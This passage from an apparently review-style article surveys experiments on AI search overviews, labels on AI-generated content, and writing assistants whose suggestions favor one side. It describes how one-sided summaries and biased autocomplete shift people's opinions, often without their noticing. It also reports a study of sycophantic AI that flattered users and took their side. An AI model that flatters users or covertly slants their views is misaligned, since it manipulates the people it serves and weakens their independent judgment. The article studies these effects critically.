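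Participants' scores on the User Engagement Scale, which averaged 3.6 out of 5, did not correlate significantly with their gaze. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because participants filled in the questionnaire only once, after all ten tasks, and a sample this small can reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.45 or more.

The attention paid to the overview did not reflect general trust in it. Of the 33 people who answered a written question about trust, 15 found the search links more trustworthy, 12 found the AI more trustworthy, and six gave mixed answers. Asked which was more useful, 15 chose the overview and 12 the search links. People who trusted the search links often said they wanted to know where the information came from, and four complained that the overview did not cite its sources. The researchers had removed the source links from Google's overviews because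 the links caused problems with the eye-tracking equipment. If the source links had been left in, more people might have trusted the overview than the search links.

### Whether people read on

Eight of those participants mentioned a need to check AI summaries, and some said they had used the links to do so. On Google, few people seem to follow the links. Chapekis and colleagues found that users clicked a search result on 8 percent of visits to pages with an overview and 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the overview on about 1 percent of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26 percent of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 16 percent of visits to pages without one.

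These differences don't show that overviews stop people reading, because Google shows overviews for some kinds of question more than others. Somebody who wants to know the boiling point of water, for example, has no reason to click. The differences remained after the team adjusted for the length and wording of the query, but neither reliably indicates whether a question has a quick answer. The team also reconstructed the results pages in April, after the searches, so it may have misclassified some of them.

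A randomized experiment had more mixed results. In *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) analyzed a trial with 37,561 readers of The Washington Post. The newspaper showed a random group an AI answer above the ordinary results when they searched its site. The share of searches followed by a click on an ordinary result fell by 21 percentage points, but clicks on the articles cited in the answer rose by 14 points and follow-up searches by 11. In both groups, about 21 percent of searches ended the visit. These results need not conflict with the Google figures, because newspaper readers are probably keener to open an article than the average Google user. If the Google figures are roughly right, though, the overview is often the only text on the subject that a person reads before moving on.

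### How far a one-sided summary moves opinions

Xu and colleagues showed 2,004 American adults a mock search results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Everyone given the same topic saw the same twelve results in random order. Four were about benefits, four were about harms and four were neutral. The control group saw only these results. The other participants also saw an overview of about 100 words, written by the language model GPT-4o from the same results. GPT-4o had been instructed to cover only the benefits or only the harms. One raw-milk overview suggested that the milk might protect children against asthma, and the other warned of E. coli and kidney failure. Half of these participants saw the overview at the top of the page, and half saw it in the middle.

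Participants could not click on anything. After reading, they rated the practice on three six-point scales (bad to good, harmful to beneficial, foolish to wise), which the team averaged into an attitude score. They also rated how likely they were to engage in the practice themselves and how much they supported a related policy. The table shows differences from the control group in scale points, with Cohen's d in brackets.

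| Outcome | Benefit summary | Harm summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | +0.38 (0.25) | −0.40 (−0.27) |
| Intention | +0.15 (0.09), not significant | −0.35 (−0.21) |
| Policy support | +0.06 (0.04), not significant | −0.34 (−0.23) |

Each effect on attitudes is small by the usual convention, but the two summaries shifted attitudes in opposite directions. After around a minute and a half on a page with the same twelve results, the two groups' average attitudes were 0.77 points apart, or about half a standard deviation.

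The evidence on intentions and policy is weaker than the abstract suggests. Xu and colleagues conclude that the summaries shifted all three outcomes, but they tested the benefit and harm summaries jointly, and a joint test can be significant when only one of the two has an effect. For intentions and policy, only the harm summary had a clear effect. The difference in strength between the two kinds of summary was not significant, so these results don't show that warnings persuade people and praise doesn't. The policy result also depends on how the team scored it. They asked participants about support for restrictions, such as limits on the sale of raw milk, so a fall in scores after reading about harms counts as movement toward the summary only if the team had reversed the scores.

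The team preregistered the experiment, publishing its hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. It afterward switched to the joint tests and added adjustments for participants' familiarity with the subject and trust in AI. The main result still holds. The unadjusted averages were 3.43 for the control group, 3.81 after a benefit summary and 3.05 after a harm summary, a shift of 0.38 in each direction.

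The cause of the shift is less certain than its size. The team wrote the summaries from results that everyone could read, so the summaries mainly selected and repeated available information. The experiment had no balanced summary or summary by a human editor for comparison, so it measures the effect of a one-sided paragraph in a prominent box. A paragraph written by a person might have had as large an effect, and an AI overview that covered both sides might have had none.

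Xu and colleagues also argue that extra time on the page can't explain the effect, because reading times did not differ significantly among the five groups. But the four groups with a summary averaged 95 to 103 seconds on the page, while the control group averaged 86. Pooled together, the four groups spent about 12 seconds longer than the control group, a difference that would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. Twelve seconds is also rather short for reading 100 extra words, so people with a summary probably read more in total but spent less time on the twelve results. Their views may have shifted partly because they read less of the other side. Gaze recordings could have shown whether they did spend less time on the results.

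### Top or middle

Anchoring is the tendency to rely too heavily on the first piece of information one meets. Xu and colleagues expected summaries at the top of the page to act as anchors and so have more influence than summaries in the middle. They found some support for this in attitudes. A harm summary lowered attitudes by 0.26 points more at the top than in the middle (d = 0.17). A benefit summary raised them by 0.15 points more at the top (d = 0.10), but this difference was not significant on its own. Placement had no detectable effect on intentions or policy support.

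Summaries still influenced attitudes when they appeared in the middle of the page, though less than at the top. Compared with the control group, benefit summaries raised the average attitude by 0.46 points at the top and 0.31 in the middle, and harm summaries lowered it by 0.51 and 0.26. On these figures, if a search company moved its overviews halfway down the page, they would still have half to two-thirds of their effect.

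Anchoring is also only one explanation for the rest. Another is that more people may read a summary when it comes first. About 78 percent of participants with a summary at the top said they had noticed and read it, compared with about 73 percent of those with one in the middle. That gap could easily be chance, and it was wider for benefit summaries, where placement made less difference to attitudes, which counts somewhat against this second explanation. But participants who said they had read the summary may have done anything from glancing at it to reading it carefully, and the gaze study suggests that people read less thoroughly as they go down a page.

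### Who moves more, and who notices

Benefit summaries had more effect on people who said they knew little about the subject. The effect on attitudes shrank by 0.19 points with each step up the six-point familiarity scale, and grew by 0.25 points with each step up a similar scale of trust in AI. Neither familiarity nor trust detectably changed the effect of harm summaries on attitudes, but people who trusted AI more shifted further on intentions and policy after reading one.

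Overviews plausibly have the most influence over uninformed people who trust machines, but another experiment should test this by measuring these traits before participants see the page. Xu and colleagues asked about familiarity afterwards, to avoid drawing attention to the subject, and reading a summary may have made participants feel better informed. The team also tested many interactions between participants' traits and the overviews' effect without firm predictions, and found only some of them.

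About a fifth of participants (387 people) were wrong about whether their page had contained an AI summary. One of them later wrote to the researchers to correct the mistake, explaining that other parts of the page had taken up all their attention. The main results were much the same without these 387 people. A better test of awareness would be to look only at people who missed the summary's label. If their views shifted as much as everyone else's, they were influenced by something they could not have reported.

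### Slanted links under an AI overview

That experiment paired one-sided summaries with balanced links. In *From SERPs to Sound*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) instead slanted the order of the links, and combined the search page with an AI-generated podcast. They analyzed data from 483 Americans on six subjects, including abortion, gun control and cell phone radiation. Every search page had a short AI overview above ten results, five on each side, which it summarized. In the slanted versions, one side's results came first. In the podcast, two synthetic hosts discussed the subject. For the slanted versions, the researchers told the software to focus on sources from one side. Some participants listened first and others searched first. They gave their view on a seven-point scale before the first task, between the two and after the second.

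Wang and colleagues' statistics don't support their claim that people who began with the podcast changed their attitudes more (a small effect, d = 0.10). They model each person's attitude as a starting value plus a separate change after each medium. The significant coefficient (p = .034) is for the starting value, so the podcast-first group already held somewhat more favorable views before hearing or reading anything. This can happen by chance even with random assignment. The order had no significant effect on either change. The share of people whose final rating matched their starting one was also nearly the same in both groups, at 42 and 41 percent.

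A different comparison in the same paper is more interesting. The team estimated how far attitudes moved after each slanted version, relative to the neutral one. Sorting these estimates by medium gives the following shifts, where an asterisk marks a significant result:

| What participants had just used | Slanted in favor | Slanted against |
|---|---|---|
| Podcast, heard first | +0.64* | −0.44 |
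| Podcast, heard second | +0.17 | −0.51* |
| Search page, seen first | −0.16 | +0.35 |
| Search page, seen second | −0.28 | −0.17 |

Attitudes moved toward the slant in all four cases after the podcast, but in one of four after the search page. The overview summarized results from both sides, so it may have given people a balanced account that canceled the effect of the links' slanted order. This would fit with the larger shifts that one-sided overviews produced in the health experiment. But the experiment can't test this explanation because every search page had an overview. Some of the pattern may also be noise, since there were about 80 people for each combination of order and slant.

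### An experiment that would record both

The gaze and attitude results together don't show that overviews persuade people because people look at them for so long. Allawati and colleagues left out health and politics to avoid making participants uncomfortable, so their figures come from questions on which few people take sides. Someone with a firm view on fluoride might skip an overview she disagrees with, or reread it looking for flaws. Xu and colleagues chose subjects on which people do have views, but their participants had no question of their own to answer and no links to open.

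An experiment could combine the two. Participants would rate their views on several disputed subjects, among unrelated questions, a few weeks before coming to the laboratory. There they would search for those subjects on pages with working links while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. For each person and subject, a computer would randomly assign a page with a summary favoring one side, a summary favoring the other, a balanced summary or no summary. Participants would then rate their views again. Some pages would show the summary's text as an ordinary search result, which would separate the effect of the text from that of the box around it.

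A study needs roughly 16 divided by d squared people in each group. Comparing a one-sided summary with no summary therefore takes about 250 people per group if d is 0.25, while comparing two opposite summaries, with a d of about 0.52, takes about 60. The second comparison would require 120 laboratory sessions, more than in any of the 23 gaze studies in Resulbegoviq and colleagues' review, but a well-funded team could manage it. Fewer people would be needed if each searched for several subjects. Testing the effect of placement, with a d of 0.17, would take more than 500 people per group, and researchers would probably have to track gaze through participants' own webcams and accept the loss of data.

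Recording gaze and opinions together still wouldn't show whether looking at the summary changes opinions, because readers who spend longer on it may already have been inclined to accept it. To test this, researchers would have to change how much people look, for instance by hiding the summary behind a "show more" button for half of them. Anchoring needs a separate test, in which everyone reads the summary for the same length of time, either before or after the links. If the summary changes opinions more when it comes first, differences in reading time can't be the reason.

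### When people write their own questions

In the gaze, health and podcast experiments, researchers gave participants the results page. Outside the laboratory, people type their own queries, and the wording can already favor one side. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) examined this in *Generative Echo Chamber?* by asking 115 Americans to look up universal health care, funding for sanctuary cities or student loan forgiveness and then write a short essay. A third used an ordinary search engine and the rest used a GPT-4 chatbot, with or without links to its sources. All three systems drew on the same balanced set of 47 documents for each subject.

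The researchers scored how one-sided each person's queries were by subtracting the percentage that opposed her existing view from the percentage that supported it. Someone who asked five questions, three for her side and two for the other, would score 20 percent. The average was 1.5 percent for the search engine and 15 to 16 percent for the two chatbots. Source links made no difference. People made only three or four queries each, so a score of 15 percent means about one more supporting than opposing query for every two people. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people express more opinions in full sentences than in keywords, and that a chat feels like a conversation, where opinions are normal.

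One-sided questions did not lead to more one-sided positions. Stated views barely moved in any group, and essays favored the writer's own side by about 35 percentage points whichever system people had used. But with only 37 to 40 people per group, the experiment could have missed a small or moderate difference. The groups did differ in their reactions to two new articles, one from each side, that everyone read afterward. Chatbot users agreed more with the article on their own side than with the opposing one by about 1.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 for search engine users. The team interprets this as a form of polarization, but that is hard to reconcile with the lack of change in stated views.

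In a second experiment, the team gave 148 more people a chatbot that either agreed or disagreed with their view, and compared them with the 75 who had used the neutral versions. The agreeing chatbot raised the one-sidedness of people's queries to 43 percent, from 16 percent with the neutral versions. It may also have made their views slightly more extreme, by 0.27 points on a six-point scale (p = .053). The disagreeing chatbot had little effect on people's queries or views, but their essays leaned toward their own side by only 16 points, so they seem to have used the opposing material without adopting it. People noticed a lean more easily when it went against them. They rated the agreeing chatbot as hardly more biased in their favor than the neutral versions, and the difference was not significant.

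Sharma and colleagues called for eye-tracking studies to find out what people take in from such answers. The gaze study of AI overviews provides some of that evidence, but only for questions that people have little reason to disagree about. The Washington Post trial tested their larger worry, that AI search would narrow what people read, and at first it seems to show the reverse. Lee and colleagues estimate that readers with AI answers took in news on the equivalent of 5.6 equally weighted topics, compared with 4.6 for the control group. They also took in 69 percent more information on the topics that the most readers shared.

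These figures include every AI answer that appeared on the screen, whether or not the reader read it. When Lee and colleagues counted only the articles that people opened, individual readers' topics were no more varied than the control group's. The gaze results make it easier to defend counting every answer shown, since the average participant in that study looked at the overview long enough to read it through. But the trial measured the range of topics people saw, not the range of positions on each topic. A reader who saw AI answers about immigration, schools and taxes would count as having seen varied topics, even if all three answers supported her existing views.

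## Whether knowing that a machine wrote something changes reading and judgment

In the experiment on one-sided health summaries, about a fifth of the participants were wrong about whether their page had contained an AI summary. So a reader's belief about who wrote a text can differ from the truth and from the label on the page. Resulbegoviq and colleagues distinguish actual, disclosed and perceived origin because each may affect people separately. For example, if language models write prose that is easy to skim, the mother reading an AI-generated paragraph in favor of a TikTok ban may read it differently even if she thinks a journalist wrote it. A "generated by AI" label that makes her suspicious would also do so above a journalist's paragraph.

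### Reading AI text without a label

The most direct comparison of AI and human prose comes from a Danish team that needed a lot of unfamiliar text to test screens that adapt to people with impaired vision. *Do not assume that text generated by artificial intelligence is interchangeable* (Brown, 2025) describes how the team tried about 60 versions of a prompt asking Microsoft's Copilot for passages in the styles of Hans Christian Andersen, Karen Blixen and Søren Kierkegaard. Participants then read six short texts each, some by the three writers and some by Copilot.

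People's eyes paused more briefly but more often on the AI passages, and jumped farther between pauses. This looks like skimming, and the researchers suggest that the AI text took less effort to read. But the AI passages also had shorter sentences and fewer long words than the originals, so people may simply have been responding to easier prose. However, their pupils were slightly wider when they read the imitations of Andersen and Blixen, which would normally suggest more effort. The team also asked comprehension questions, but Resulbegoviq and colleagues note that the team did not report the results, so it's unclear whether people who seemed to skim understood any less.

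The team recorded only 13 people, and the analysis included 12, according to the review, so one or two unusual readers can shift the average. The differences also varied with the author Copilot was imitating, which is a reason not to expect the same pattern from another model or another kind of text.

Research on news doesn't clearly confirm the Danish result. Prajod and colleagues write that earlier studies generally found AI-written news takes more effort to read than human-written news. However, one of the studies they cite for longer fixations on AI text appears to be the Danish one, which found shorter fixations. Another study they describe recorded readers' gaze and bodily responses to real and fake news written by people and by AI. Readers were barely better than chance at identifying the AI-generated articles, but a computer model could predict the source from the recordings. People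 may therefore process the two kinds of article differently without being able to tell them apart, though the model's predictions could also reflect differences in difficulty or style that have little to do with AI as such.

Two studies in the review suggest that the quality and content of a text matter more than its origin. In one, 82 people watched a television episode with Arabic subtitles by either GPT-4o or professional translators. Those who saw the GPT-4o subtitles made more and longer fixations on them, remembered fewer facts and followed the story less well. In the other, ten language learners looked about as long at AI feedback on their writing as at a teacher's feedback on the same aspects of it, and what the feedback was about made more difference than who gave it.

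### What a label does to reading

Prajod and colleagues tested two kinds of label on news articles. They used ChatGPT to produce a lightly edited version and a largely rewritten version of six articles from outlets such as the BBC and CNN. Participants first read four unlabeled articles. Half of them then read eight articles under a one-line label saying that an AI tool had helped to edit or write the text. The other half read the same eight articles under a longer label that also described what the tool had done, mentioned that a human had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors.

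The table shows averages per article. The gaze figures come from 30 people and the workload ratings from 34.

| Measure | No label | One-line label | Detailed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total fixation time (seconds) | 53.5 | 58.7 | 49.5 |
| Number of saccades | 208 | 222 | 187 |
| Self-rated workload (out of 30) | 9.2 | 8.9 | 9.3 |

People looked significantly longer at articles with the one-line label than at articles with the detailed one (p = .02), although the detailed label gave them more to read. They did not report that either kind was more work. Prajod and colleagues suggest that the one-line label tells readers that AI was involved but not how, so they inspect the article for clues. Several participants did complain that the one-line label was vague.

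A simpler explanation is that the one-line group happened to include slower readers. The team reports the unlabeled session only for both groups combined. If neither label had any effect, one group's labeled average would be above the combined figure and the other's about equally far below it. The results are close to that pattern, since the midpoint of the two labeled averages is 54.1 seconds, compared with 53.5 without a label, and 204 saccades, compared with 208.

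This can't be the whole explanation, because the one-line group exceeded the unlabeled average on lifestyle articles but not on political ones. But the p-value overstates the evidence for an effect, because the reported test statistic is about what one would get if all 240 labeled readings were treated as independent. Comparing each group with its own unlabeled session would be a better test.

Labels on pictures also seem to change how people look at them. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) showed 30 people real and AI-generated faces labeled "Made with AI," labeled "Made by a human" or left unlabeled. Some of the labels were false, which let the team separate the effect of the label from that of the picture. Labeled faces drew more but shorter fixations, with no increase in total viewing time. Some of this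 difference may come from people glancing back and forth between the label and the face.

### Opinions and eye movements can part ways

Experiments with pictures show that changes in gaze and changes in judgment do not always occur together. In *Human creativity versus artificial intelligence*, Cunningham, Radvansky and Brockmole (2025) showed 92 students 24 biblical scenes, all made by the image generator DALL-E 2. They told half the students that people taking a college course on the Bible in art had made the pictures, and the other half that an AI had made them. Each picture stayed on the screen for ten seconds.

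Students who thought people had made the pictures rated them 5.12 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.47 among the other students. The paper reports an effect size of 0.22, but its averages and standard deviations imply a d of about 0.73, which is fairly large. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the seven gaze measures, which included the number and length of fixations, how widely students looked around, and pupil size.

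The students' beliefs therefore changed their opinions of the pictures but had no detectable effect on how they looked at them. Because each picture was shown for a fixed ten seconds, nobody could linger or move on early, so a difference in viewing time would have been hard to find. In an earlier study by Zhou and Kawabata, people had up to 20 seconds to view each painting, and they looked about a third of a second longer at those they judged to be human-made. With 46 students in each group, Cunningham and colleagues could also have missed a small difference in gaze.

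In one video experiment, people's eye movements were linked to whether they thought a clip was AI-generated, but hardly at all to whether it actually was. In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had 40 people watch five-second clips, half real and half AI-generated. In one task people described what happened, and in the other they judged whether the clip was AI-generated, which they got right 66 percent of the time. Their eyes moved in much the same way over real and AI-generated clips. But during the second task, people made significantly more fixations on an AI-generated clip when they judged it to be real than when they recognized it as AI.

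Shi, Jiang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that where people look depends on whether they think a video is real. But people gave their verdict after watching, so where they looked could instead have influenced their verdict. In one clip, a tennis ball slowly changed color, and people who missed the error had looked more at other parts of the scene. They may have judged the clip real because they were looking elsewhere. To show that belief changes gaze, researchers would have to assign the belief, as Cunningham and colleagues did.

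Equal looking time therefore doesn't show that readers regard AI and human work equally. Gaze can still be useful evidence of judgment. *Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts* (2026) reports that recordings of people's eye movements as they read AI-written passages helped predict how good they thought the passages were, beyond what a standard measure of the text's predictability could do. However, readers can judge a passage to be well written without being persuaded by it.

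A review by Resulbegoviq and colleagues shows how rarely researchers have studied gaze and stated views together. The reviewers searched three databases in July 2026 and found 896 records. Of the 23 studies that qualified, seven tested whether people could recognize AI content, five measured learning or comprehension, three measured liking and one measured trustworthiness. The review does not list change of opinion among the outcomes. The experiment on AI persona debates measured both gaze and stated views, but it is not among the 23.

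### Trust in the writer and agreement with the message

Questionnaire results have been more consistent than gaze results. People usually think less of a text, or of whoever produced it, when they believe AI was involved. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 people, in which disclosing AI use reduced trust because people saw it as less legitimate. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes an experiment in which an "AI-generated" label made headlines seem less accurate, whether they were true or false and whether a person or a machine had written them. The researchers suspected that people took the label to mean that no human had supervised the work.

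Part of this gap may arise because people rate text higher when they think a human wrote it. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), 505 people rated comments that the researchers attributed to different sources. Average trust was 3.69 for a human commenter and 2.93 for an AI, with joint authorship in between. The human label raised trust above the level in the control group, but the paper reports no such difference between the AI label and the control. Researchers who compare only "human" with "AI" can't tell whether the human label raises ratings or the AI label lowers them.

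Knowing that AI was involved can also lower people's opinion of the author without changing their opinion of the text. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes a study by Rae in which people trusted the quality of a text equally with and without a disclosure, but thought writers who had used AI were less qualified and had made less effort. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that people rated a source of advice as less competent when they knew it was an AI, but their opinion of the advice and their intention to use it did not change.

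The same survey cites an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. These judgments don't show whether the arguments changed anyone's views. A parent could call an AI's case for a TikTok ban unconvincing and still become more favorable to the ban, or praise the case and not change her view. Researchers can tell whether her view changed only by asking for it before and after she reads the case.

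### Whether a label makes an argument less persuasive

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested with 1,601 Americans whether labeling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive. Each participant read one message by GPT-4o in favor of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes or allowing drug imports. The researchers chose policies on which few people have firm views, so that the messages would have a persuasive effect that a label could reduce. A third of the participants read that an expert AI model had written the message, a third read that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. All participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading the message.

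Support rose by an average of 9.7 points. The table compares the increase with the AI label with the increase in the other two groups.

| Comparison | Difference in points | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI label and human label | −1.04 | −2.89 to 0.80 |
| AI label and no label | +0.11 | −1.73 to 1.96 |

Neither difference was significant. The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or on whether they would share it. 95 percent of those shown the AI label and 89 percent of those shown the human label believed what it said, so people hadn't just ignored the labels.

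The comparison with no label matters most for policy, because laws that require labels on AI content, such as the European Union's AI Act, would generally leave human writing unmarked. The interval suggests that a label would remove at most 1.7 of the 9.7 points, or about a fifth of the effect. However, 31 percent of the people without a label already thought an AI had written the message, so a label would have given them no new information. The label's flattering wording, "expert AI model", may also have mattered. It could explain why the label did not make the message seem less accurate, although plainer labels lowered the perceived accuracy of headlines.

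The results rule out a penalty for the AI label less firmly when it is compared with the human label. When Gallegos and colleagues dropped people who didn't believe their label, the difference grew to 1.8 points and was close to significant (p = .063). This analysis is less trustworthy than the main one because it removed 74 people from the human-label group and only 29 from the AI-label group, so the groups were no longer strictly random. Older participants also responded about 3 points less to the AI label than to the human one (p = .044 after correction for multiple tests). This age difference is worth testing again, particularly because the other four traits the team examined showed no such effect.

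A later experiment found the same for conversations. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy, and some of them saw the European Union's label for AI-generated content. Support rose by 13.1 points with the label and 12.6 without it. A planned equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is too small to matter, ruled out any effect of the label larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Almost everyone (98 percent) remembered the label correctly. But people probably assume a chatbot is an AI anyway, so this is a weaker test of disclosure than labeling an article whose author readers would otherwise have to guess.

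*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) shows that people can trust an AI less without becoming much harder to influence. Its 2,610 participants used a sycophantic AI, one that tended to flatter them and take their side. Labels that warned of the sycophancy lowered trust slightly (effect sizes between 0.11 and 0.18) but had little effect on how far people followed the advice. A plain AI disclosure made no detectable difference.

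### Where the source did matter

*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs not because of but despite being perceived as AI* reports the clearest contrary result. People discussed a conspiracy theory with a chatbot that was described to some as an AI and to others as a person, such as a journalist or a communication student, but had the same instructions in both cases. Compared with a control group, confidence in the theory fell by 13.8 points when people thought they were talking to a person and by about 7.9 when they knew it was an AI.

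This difference of 5.9 points is larger than any effect consistent with the experiments on policy messages. It should be read with caution because the team excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human. Only people in the human-label group could be excluded for this reason, and suspicious people may also be harder to talk out of a conspiracy theory. The researchers compared the excluded participants with the rest to see whether this could explain the result, and the effect held up in several other checks.

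If the effect is real, the topic may explain it. Someone who believes officials are hiding the truth about a disease may trust a machine built by a large company even less than most people do. Talking with a person also creates social pressure that a written message doesn't, such as the wish to seem reasonable to a journalist. The experiment had no group that discussed the theory with an unlabeled chatbot, so it can't show that an honest label weakens an AI's case. Pretending to be human may instead strengthen that case, which would fit the extra trust that human commenters received in *Label Over Logic?*.

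There is some evidence of a penalty for written messages too. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes experiments by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of false health claims less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this. Gallegos and colleagues, who had GPT-4o write messages based on evidence and expert opinion, suggest that such messages may suffer little from an AI label because readers can judge the reasons for themselves, and that personal stories might suffer more. Readers can't check a story about a sick child by reasoning about it, and the story loses most of its force if the child never existed.

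The same reasoning may explain why labels work better on images. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labeling AI-generated pictures in social media posts reduced people's belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in another, and made people somewhat less willing to share the posts. A photograph of a flooded street is evidence of a flood only if a camera took it, so learning that an AI made it removes the reason to believe it. Learning who wrote an argument that a TikTok ban would help pupils concentrate doesn't make the argument any better or worse.

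Most of these persuasion experiments showed each person a single message or conversation, so they may understate the effect of labels when people see many texts side by side. Mitrevska and colleagues describe an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues on Airbnb hosts' profiles, all human-written. People trusted a profile less if they thought it was AI-written, but only when they believed they were looking at a mixture of AI and human profiles. Search results and social media feeds also mix AI and human writing. A fairer test of a labeling law would show people a page of arguments, label only the AI-written ones, and measure whether readers' views move toward the unlabeled arguments.

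## Writing assistants that suggest opinions

A label can tell readers that an AI wrote a text, but people now write many texts with an AI's help. Suppose the mother from the school-board example decides to email the board. She types "I think a TikTok ban would" and pauses, and her email program suggests "help pupils concentrate in class." She can accept the phrase or write something else. If most of the suggestions favor a ban, her email may support it more strongly than she intended. She may also come to favor the ban more herself, and her email may persuade the people who read it.

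### An assistant with a hidden lean

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested how a writing assistant that suggests opinions affects the text and the writer's views. They asked 1,506 American adults to write at least five sentences in reply to a mock Reddit post asking whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without an assistant. The rest had one built on GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT. When they paused for about a second and a half, a suggestion appeared at the cursor in gray, letter by letter, and they could accept it word by word with the tab key.

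The researchers used hidden instructions to make the assistant favor one side. Before the writer's text, they inserted a request to explain why social media is good for society or, for another group, why it is bad. The model still tended to follow whatever opinion the writer had already expressed, so they inserted a second request just before the writer's latest sentence. With both requests in place, 86 percent of the assistant's full-sentence suggestions supported the intended side, as did 62 percent of its completions of sentences the writer had begun.

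Another 500 people judged the finished posts sentence by sentence. People who wrote without an assistant argued that social media is good in 28 percent of their sentences and bad in 38 percent. Jakesch and colleagues report that people with the favorable assistant were 2.04 times more likely to argue that it is good, and people with the critical one 2.0 times more likely to argue that it is bad. These two multiples come from a logistic regression, so they are probably odds ratios. In that case, the share of favorable sentences rose from 28 percent to about 44 percent, rather than 57. Each assistant shifted the average opinion in the posts by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.5).

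Writers' own views shifted less. In a later survey, 45 percent of those who had used the favorable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who had written without an assistant (d = 0.22). The critical assistant shifted answers the other way by a similar amount (d = 0.19). These effects are about as large as those of the one-sided search summaries on attitudes to raw milk or fluoride.

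Because the control group had no assistant, these comparisons combine the effect of the assistant's lean with the effect of having any assistant. Comparing the two assistants with each other avoids this problem, and their users' views differed by about 0.4 standard deviations. The team didn't ask participants for their views before the writing task, because stating a view might make them stick to it. Participants were asked afterward to recall their earlier views, but the assistant had affected those answers too, by 0.14 standard deviations. This doesn't affect the main result, which rests on random assignment, but it makes it harder to compare writers who agreed with the assistant and those who didn't.

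### What people did with the suggestions

Participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences entirely themselves, wrote another 25 percent jointly with the assistant and accepted 11.5 percent as the assistant suggested them. About one in four participants accepted none of its text, while one in ten took more than three-quarters of their post from it.

The suggestions saved little time. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed 1,291 of the sessions. People with an assistant accepted about 31 percent of their text from it but finished only 7.5 percent sooner, in about 249 seconds instead of 269. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds. The control group had no assistant, but based on how often and how long they paused, suggestions would have been on their screens for only 72 seconds. People with the assistant therefore seem to have spent about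 40 extra seconds reading suggestions and deciding what to do with them.

To find out what happens in those seconds, Bhat and colleagues had 19 more people write with a similar assistant, then interviewed them while replaying the session. Several said that suggestions arrived while they were still working out what to say. They began asking themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of what they thought. Bhat and colleagues call this reactive writing. Suggestions were easy to agree with. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong." A person can believe both that social media spreads fake news and that it keeps families in touch, and the assistant's slant then influences which belief they write about.

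Suggestions may also have influenced what people wrote even when they rejected them. Bhat and colleagues sorted the text into 20 topics, such as loneliness and global connections. When a person had seen at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that they wrote about it in their own words were 65 percent higher. In the interviews, two people said they had written about a topic because they wanted to argue against the suggestion. But the assistant continued what people had already written, so somebody who had begun a sentence about addiction would see suggestions about addiction. The differences between the randomly assigned groups are better evidence that the assistant introduced topics. People with the critical assistant devoted more of their posts to addiction, bullying and loneliness than the control group did. Those posts include suggestions that people accepted, however, so this comparison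 can't show how much the suggestions changed what people wrote unaided.

### More issues, and warnings that did not help

Several of the same researchers have since run two more experiments, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardized testing in education. One group wrote alone. Another received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all meant to favor testing. A third read a fixed list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without an assistant. The researchers included unrelated questions in the final survey to hide its purpose.

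People who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its side on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. The list had a weaker effect. Dolan doesn't give the standard deviation, but it is usually between 1 and 1.5 points on five-point opinion scales, which would make d about 0.3 to 0.5. That is larger than the effect on views in the 2023 experiment.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, this time with GPT-4. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The team had asked everyone for their opinions weeks earlier, so it could measure how far each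 person moved. Only participants who had the assistant moved toward the side it favored. Jakesch and colleagues had deliberately picked a subject on which few people have entrenched views, but the effect also appeared here. Dolan gives no separate figures for the four issues, so a large shift on fracking could hide a small one on the death penalty.

Few people noticed that the assistant favored one side. About three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced," and most denied that it had influenced them. Similarly, in the 2023 experiment, only 10 percent of writers noticed that the assistant was unbalanced when it took their side, and 30 percent noticed when it took the other side. Oddly, people who already agreed with the assistant were more likely to say that it had inspired or changed their argument (34 percent, compared with about 20 percent of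 those who disagreed). They had also accepted more of its text, so they may have been reporting how much of it they had used.

In the second of the newer experiments, the team warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it immediately afterward. Neither reduced the shift, as Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. The result fits the experiment on sycophantic AI, in which warning labels lowered trust but hardly changed how much people followed the advice.

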